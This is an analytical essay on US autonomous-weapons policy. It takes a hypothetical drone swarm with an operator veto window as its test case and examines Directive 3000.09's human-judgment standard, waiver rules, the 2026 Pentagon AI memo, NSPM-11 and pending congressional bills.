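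Saxon expects the problem to get worse. In his chapter *A human touch* (2016), he predicts that faster weapons will eventually make the directive's standard "ineffective and irrelevant". His thesis describes swarms as a tipping point, because machines that coordinate among themselves leave less and less room for human reasoning, and supervisors become less likely to step in when lives depend on speed. But speed is partly a choice. A swarm hunting parked vehicles can announce its targets more slowly and lose only a few minutes, while a gun defending a ship from missiles can't wait that long. His prediction therefore depends on whether commanders will accept that delay when an enemy might not. He gives good reasons to doubt that they will, including a colonel's remark that the decisions behind new automated systems are mainly about "speed of service".

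Sharkey rejects the approval scheme (level 3) as well as the veto, so anyone who uses his ranking to reject a veto window can't simply propose approval instead. He relies on an experiment by Cummings with software for redirecting Tomahawk missiles, in which operators who only had to approve recommendations became significantly less accurate when the recommendations were wrong. He also blames both Patriot shootdowns on a fast veto, but the crew that destroyed the Tornado probably approved the shot, so that case supports his view of level 3 instead.

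Sharkey lists five conditions for meaningful control, among them "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, active mental participation in the attack and enough time to deliberate. Saxon objects that the law of war doesn't require full awareness, which commanders can rarely achieve in combat. He adds that requiring people to react to changes since the attack was planned would outlaw artillery and any missile that crews can't redirect in flight. Requiring active participation, he argues, would outlaw the Phalanx guns that ships have used for decades. He is right about the law, but the directive is a policy, and the Pentagon may require more than the law does. Officials could reasonably expect more deliberation before an attack on a truck on a farm road than before the interception of a missile seconds from a ship.

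Saxon's own test is more useful for the swarm. He argues that people must make the decisions that weigh complex or conflicting values, above all whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. He thinks people matter less in finding and combining data, or in close combat far from civilians. American forces already divide such decisions into steps. Saxon lists five questions that they must consider when estimating collateral damage:

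- Has someone positively identified the target?
- Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
- Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
- If not, how many civilians is the attack likely to injure or kill?
- Would that be excessive, and should a higher commander decide?

In 8 seconds, an operator might answer the first question and perhaps part of the second, but she can't work through the other three. A close-up picture of a vehicle may not show the house next to it. The commander could answer most of these questions before launch, for example by forbidding attacks near buildings and capping the size of the warheads, which would give the operator a manageable job. If the commander leaves them to be answered vehicle by vehicle, the swarm doesn't allow an appropriate level of human judgment under either reading,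 because nobody can make the decisions the plan requires.

The case against the swarm is therefore convincing for the farmland mission but much weaker for the evacuated zone, where the swarm fails only on the strict attack-by-attack reading. The directive's text doesn't support that reading.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

New information can arrive after a good decision to attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection. They must do the same if they can now expect excessive harm to civilians.

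The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 57 does not bind it as treaty law. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that the principle of precaution still binds the country as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as a matter of obligation. The International Committee of the Red Cross's study of customary law includes a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. The US government has disputed parts of that study, so its wording doesn't settle what American forces must do. But the Law of War Manual requires feasible precautions in planning and conducting attacks.

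The dispute over the status of Article 57 hardly matters in clear cases. If an operator realizes that the next target is an ambulance and can stop the drone, letting the timer run out would amount to a deliberate attack on a protected vehicle, which the United States accepts is forbidden.

It is less clear whether the law requires that someone be able to stop a weapon. McFarland (2022), in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, observes that some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, but that states in practice tolerate weapons that nobody can control once they are deployed. Crews can't guide every missile in flight, and mines may lie for long periods without direct supervision. Saxon recounts that when American cruise missiles were already on their way to Iraqi intelligence headquarters in Baghdad, President Clinton was aghast to learn that they carried no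 cameras and that nobody could turn them back.

A person chooses the building a cruise missile will strike, but an autonomous weapon can select its own target. Saxon argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon may lose the ability to take further precautions. Before launching, she must therefore ensure either that the software can comply with Article 57 or that using the weapon is itself a feasible precaution. A working veto gives her another way to respond to new information. Because it makes stopping an attack feasible, her side is legally expected to use it.

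The veto is most valuable for facts that no one could have known at launch, such as an enemy's surrender. Saxon thinks it would be unlawful to launch an autonomous weapon that can't recognize when an enemy is clearly giving up. Most software trained to find armored vehicles would not detect a white flag on a turret, but an operator might notice it at a glance. A scout might also report that refugees are crossing the search area. The commander would then need to stop all the drones at once, because vetoing attacks one by one would be too slow. The word "suspend" also suggests a control that delays an attack while someone checks, which many designs with a single abort button would lack.

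The duty applies when a problem "becomes apparent". It is hard to say that the problem was apparent to the overloaded operator, who had the picture of the ambulance on her screen but was looking at another one. But the same article requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, so a military should not be able to send its operators more pictures than they can examine and then claim that it never learned of its mistakes. Commanders who know that their operator will miss a third of the announcements can't honestly treat her silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

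An operator who must approve each attack still needs a veto, because the situation may change after she approves. A drone may need a minute to reach a vehicle, for example, and a school bus may pull up beside it in that time.

### "Meaningful human control"

Many governments and campaigners prefer a different standard, meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people, as well as weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only if people kept meaningful control over them. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Department of Defense should adopt the standard.

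Human Rights Watch prefers the term "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. It has also argued that control is more likely to give people the power to reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. A veto is that power, so a veto window does well on the physical half of the standard but may fall short on the mental half. American officials separate control from judgment for almost the opposite reason, since they think a person can have full control of a weapon without exercising any judgment.

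The new phrase wouldn't settle whether a veto is enough. One government could take meaningful control to mean informed approval of each attack, while another could accept an operator who watches and can object. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premises that a weapon with no human control is unacceptable and that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue, without real awareness, doesn't count as control. They leave open how far away in distance or time a person may be from an act and still control it. The two readings of the directive differ on the same question.

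*Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), identifies three ways to control an autonomous weapon: limits on the weapon itself, limits on where troops use it, and interaction between people and the machine during use. A veto is a form of interaction during use, while the commander's search area and ban on attacks near the village limit where troops use the weapon. Under either standard, strict limits of one kind could arguably make up for weak control of another.

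The two vocabularies have been converging. The draft text that diplomats were negotiating at the UN in 2025 called for human judgment and control suited to the context, combining "judgment", the term the United States prefers, with "control", which it resists. The United States used "human control" in a February 2023 version of its political declaration on military AI, but only for decisions about nuclear weapons. For other weapons, the declaration referred to appropriate levels of human judgment.

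### Facts that would change the answer

Whichever reading reviewers adopt, they would need to know much the same things about a swarm, though they would give them different weight.

| Fact about the swarm or mission | Commander reading | Attack-by-attack reading (looser version) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians have left the search area | Often decisive in the swarm's favor | Helps, but someone must still be able to stop mistakes |
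| Intelligence is a day old | Weakens the decision to launch | Matters less if the operator has a clear view |
| Tests show one wrong label in a thousand in similar terrain | Strong support | Some support, since rare errors still need catching |
| Announcements come faster than the operator can judge them | Matters if the commander counted on the veto | Usually decisive against the swarm |
| The operator can pause the timer | Minor | Strong support, if she has time to use it |
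| Drones strike after losing their link | Acceptable if the commander planned for it | Decisive against the swarm |
| No attacks near buildings | Strong support | Helps by leaving fewer hard judgments |

Most of these facts depend on the mission, but the directive's requirement applies to the swarm's design. The three senior officials approve a swarm long before anyone knows whether it will fly over an evacuated battlefield or farmland. They could approve it only for use under certain conditions, such as in areas without civilians or below a maximum rate of announcements per operator. A brigade that wanted to use the same drones over farmland would then have to slow them down, add operators or ask for a new approval.

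## Waivers, presidential orders and Congress: how firmly the rules bind

Conditions like these would bind the brigade but not the Pentagon's leaders. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for a single weapon. Neither official can set aside the law of war or an act of Congress, but Congress has mostly asked for reports about autonomous weapons rather than telling the department which ones it may build. For example, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

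### What the deputy secretary can waive

Both versions of the directive allow a waiver when the military urgently needs a weapon. The 2012 version did not let the deputy secretary waive the legal review, but the Department of Defense dropped that exception in 2023. The deputy secretary can now waive paragraph 1.2.c, which requires the three officials' approval, and all of Section 4, which lists what they must verify, including that a legal review has been completed.

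A waiver from the deputy secretary would remove the senior officials' check that lawyers had finished reviewing the swarm, but the legal review would still be required. Paragraph 2.9.c separately requires the armed services to ensure that lawyers review the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons they buy or modify. The waiver clause doesn't cover that paragraph, which also relies on other Pentagon directives.

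| Requirement for the swarm | Does the 2023 waiver clause cover it? |
|---|---|
| Approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding | Yes |
| Their check that a demonstration has shown people can exercise human judgment | Yes |
| Their check that lawyers have completed a legal review | Yes |
| The legal review itself | No |
| A design that allows appropriate levels of human judgment | No |
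| Realistic testing | No |
| Certified training for operators | No |

With a waiver, the Army would still have to design the swarm for human judgment, test it and train its operators. The department's chief weapons tester would still evaluate the swarm if it came under that office's oversight. But the three senior officials would not have to confirm that an operator can stop a mistaken attack in 20 seconds. The Army, which would urgently want the weapon, would largely decide for itself whether an operator could do so.

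The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for policy, research and acquisition can each request a waiver. If the under secretary for policy refused to approve the swarm because operators in a trial had let too many wrong targets through, the vice chairman could ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The clause requires an "urgent military need" but doesn't define the phrase, and it sets no time limit on a waiver.

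### Notice to Congress within 30 days

A proposal to make the Pentagon tell Congress about these waivers became law in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the secretary must notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive". The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, but the secretary may add a classified annex.

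If the deputy secretary waived the review for the swarm, the committees would find out, but the drones might already have flown a month of missions. Members could then hold hearings or try to cut the program's funding. The law doesn't let them block the waiver, and the law doesn't apply if officials decide the swarm never needed the review.

### The January 2026 memo on military AI

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), started seven projects. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology developers to find and test new ways of fighting with AI. Hegseth judged that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

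According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The group argued that putting rapid adoption first would violate that standard.

The memo's text doesn't support the claim. Hegseth didn't mention the directive or human judgment, and he didn't cancel any weapons policy. In June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive, which would make little sense if Hegseth had already removed its central requirement. The memo has a classified annex about special initiatives, so outsiders can't rule out secret exceptions, but Human Rights Watch didn't cite any. The group may be right that a rush to adopt AI will erode human judgment, but that is a prediction about how the Pentagon will behave.

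Two other orders in the memo could weaken the directive without changing its wording. Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". The senior review is non-statutory because Congress has not written it into law. Read literally, the order lets the board waive the review for an attack swarm, although the directive gives that power to the deputy secretary. The under secretary, who runs the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve the swarm before formal development.

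There is no public evidence that the board has waived a senior review. If it did, the Pentagon might argue that it need not tell Congress, because the 2026 law covers waivers "under" the directive and a waiver by the board would be under Hegseth's memo. That argument would defeat the law's evident purpose, but the wording allows it.

Hegseth also ordered the department's chief digital and AI office to bring all AI policy guidance into line with the memo. The directive requires weapons to follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, which include the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If officials rewrote those principles, the three reviewers would have to check the swarm against different standards, but the directive itself would not change and would still require human judgment.

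None of this changes the category of a swarm with a veto window. Swarm Forge could help a company test such a swarm sooner, because experiments don't need the senior review.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The memo gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On February 27, Hegseth directed that the company be designated a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon soon signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted the new language, according to Human Rights Watch.

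A supplier's terms can be stricter than the directive, which doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch describes Anthropic's limit as covering weapons that select and engage targets "with no human involvement". It isn't clear whether a swarm with a 20-second veto would fall under that limit, since an operator is involved but doesn't have to act for the attack to go ahead. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the supplier could not object to such a swarm if its use was lawful. The Pentagon would still have to follow its own directive, but it can change the directive without asking the supplier.

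### Trump's order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to have it reviewed every year. The 2012 version had lasted ten years. CSIS noted that NSPM-11 puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

Trump did not specify which parts of the directive to change. The new text has to fit the general policy in NSPM-11, which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Officials could cite the first goal to argue against the senior review or the second to defend it.

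NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A good veto window would satisfy this definition, but so might a system whose operator learned of a strike only after a drone had destroyed a tractor, since she could still correct the software or recall the other drones. Directive 3000.09 defines a supervised weapon more strictly, requiring that the operator be able to stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the Pentagon replaced that definition with controllability, a swarm could count as supervised even if nobody had a chance to veto its first strike.

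The memorandum emphasizes the chain of command and says commanders must remain accountable, but it doesn't use the phrase "human judgment". This emphasis fits more easily with judgment at launch than with judgment of each attack. But the passage on accountability mainly concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, so it is weak evidence of what the White House wants an operator to do during a countdown.

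Trump also told agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. A manufacturer that discovered its software was mistaking tractors for armored vehicles therefore could not ground the swarm on its own. It would have to warn the military, which would need its own way to stop all the drones at once.

Yearly reviews of the rules would help the Pentagon keep up with new technology. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months. But a swarm may take years to get from the start of formal development to fielding, and the rules could change several times before then. A developer who designed the operator's screen to pass the review before development might have to redesign it for the review before fielding. The changes could also make the later review easier to pass, and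 a developer who expected this would have less reason to fix a veto window that was too short.

### Gallego's questions and the Pentagon's answer

A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the rewrite. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians. He asked Hegseth to answer six questions by June 26.

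Two of the questions were about preventing friendly fire and protecting civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether those countries knew about the autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working on civilian harm. The remaining questions were about enemies who might trick a weapon into hitting the wrong people. Gallego feared that the United States could lose its bases or its permission to fly over an ally's territory after such an incident.

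That fear gives an enemy another reason to overload the operator of a swarm. The enemy might place enough decoys near a road to keep the operator busy while the drones announced a strike on an allied convoy and carried it out. The political damage might be worth more to the enemy than the loss of the convoy. Gallego did not ask about veto windows, but to answer his question about friendly fire, the Pentagon would have to explain how an operator could stop such an attack in time.

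DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described officials as hurrying to meet the 90-day deadline. When NOTUS spoke to Gallego the week after he sent the letter, Hegseth's office had not replied. A defense official told NOTUS that, under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, repeating a misreading that senior officers had voiced five years earlier.

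If "in the loop" means that a person approves each attack, the statement rules out a veto window. If it means only that a person launched the drones or could object, almost any swarm would comply. In either case, a spokesperson's statement doesn't bind the three officials who would review the swarm, so it is reassuring only if the Pentagon means it as a rule.

### The text in force in December 2026

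No revised directive was public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. On July 24, Just Security described the update as still pending. Vincent's December 2 list of deadlines for the new Autonomous Warfare Command did not include one for the directive. As far as the public record shows, the 2023 text is still in force, so an attack swarm with a veto window needs the senior review.

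Neither a manufacturer nor a human rights group could sue to enforce Trump's deadline for Hegseth to publish the update, because NSPM-11 states that it creates no right enforceable in court. Only the president and his staff can hold Hegseth to the deadline.

When a new directive appears, its list of exemptions will matter most for the swarm. The Pentagon could free the swarm from senior review by exempting supervised weapons that attack equipment, even if they aren't used for defense. It could do this without changing the definition of an autonomous weapon or the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Officials might then truthfully say that the standard had not changed, although three senior officials would no longer check whether the swarm met it.

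### The Senate committee's defense bill

Congress could prevent such a change by writing the review into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed this in its defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished drafting on June 10. Liang reported that the bill would codify the existing review process and the requirement of appropriate levels of human judgment (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). If it became law, the secretary could no longer remove either one by rewriting the directive. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive them either, because its authority covers only requirements that are not in a statute.

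With the Republican majority's agreement, the committee largely followed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee is not hostile to autonomous weapons. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The requirement for "continuous" oversight would be a problem for a drone that strikes after losing its link, because nobody is overseeing it at that moment.

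The committee's bill is more specific than the directive about what human judgment requires. As Liang describes it, a weapon must:

- allow operators to supervise it
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- provide enough data for people to monitor it
- keep records of how it selected its targets

Under the 2023 directive, the three officials may approve an autonomous weapon that nobody can override. The Senate bill appears to rule this out, so a manufacturer could not deal with an overloaded operator by removing the veto. A swarm with a 20-second window would formally satisfy the requirement for a way to intervene, and so would one with a two-second window, because Liang's account mentions no minimum time. Manual control would not help much, since an operator who took over one drone would have even less time for the other 39.

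The record-keeping would be more useful, because if a drone struck an ambulance, investigators could find out what the software had detected and whether the operator had opened the picture. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If officials counted a vetoed attack on an ambulance as a near miss, they could learn how often operators caught the software's mistakes. The Pentagon's chief testing office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against a realistic enemy, but Liang noted that the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

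Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the bill would essentially ban using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The headline's "ban on AI killer robots" overstates the bill. NOTUS pointed out that the text doesn't specify what that judgment would look like. A commander who carefully planned the swarm's mission might meet the requirement even if nobody judged the individual attacks.

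The bill adds the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which also appears in a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that the committee drew on. Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) defines the phrase as an ability that a human has. A veto gives the operator an ability whether or not she uses it, so the definition could favor a veto window. But one could also argue that an operator with too many pictures to examine doesn't really have that ability.

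Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could make a difference by codifying the central role of humans in decisions about force. His trust is reasonable for a weapon that plainly doesn't work, but less reassuring for a swarm that hits the right target 95 percent of the time, which a commander may consider reliable enough.

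### Other bills and the state of the legislation

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own defense bill on June 5. The bill would tell the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but Liang found it less specific and more deferential. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the committee also wanted the rules to cover AI that helps with operational planning, develops targets or recommends attacks. Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, called that a "big change".

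The House proposal would matter if the swarm's commander relied on AI before launch. If software suggested the search area, the acceptable risk to civilians and the time limit, and she accepted all three in a few seconds, she would have exercised little more judgment than an operator who let the timer run out. The 2023 directive covers weapons, but it is unclear whether it covers separate planning software.

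Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would require accountable individuals for each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that uses AI to recommend, prioritize or engage targets. It would therefore cover a swarm that waits for approval as well as one that attacks unless an operator vetoes it. Naming someone in advance could make commanders more careful about how many drones they give one operator. It could also leave the operator blamed for mistakes she had no time to prevent.

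The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which Representative Don Beyer and three colleagues introduced on July 16, 2026, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use an autonomous weapon for an intentionally lethal purpose. Because of the word "or", oversight alone would be enough, and an operator with a veto could provide it. The decision "to use such a system" might also mean the decision to launch the swarm, in which case the commander's order would satisfy the bill.

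None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a Senate vote to move ahead with the committee's bill failed 50 to 46 on July 14, short of the 60 votes normally needed. Senators tried again to bring up the bill on July 27. In early December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still listed only the House bill, with no compromise text. The two chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it, and the negotiators could keep the Senate's detailed requirements, adopt the House's looser instructions or drop both.
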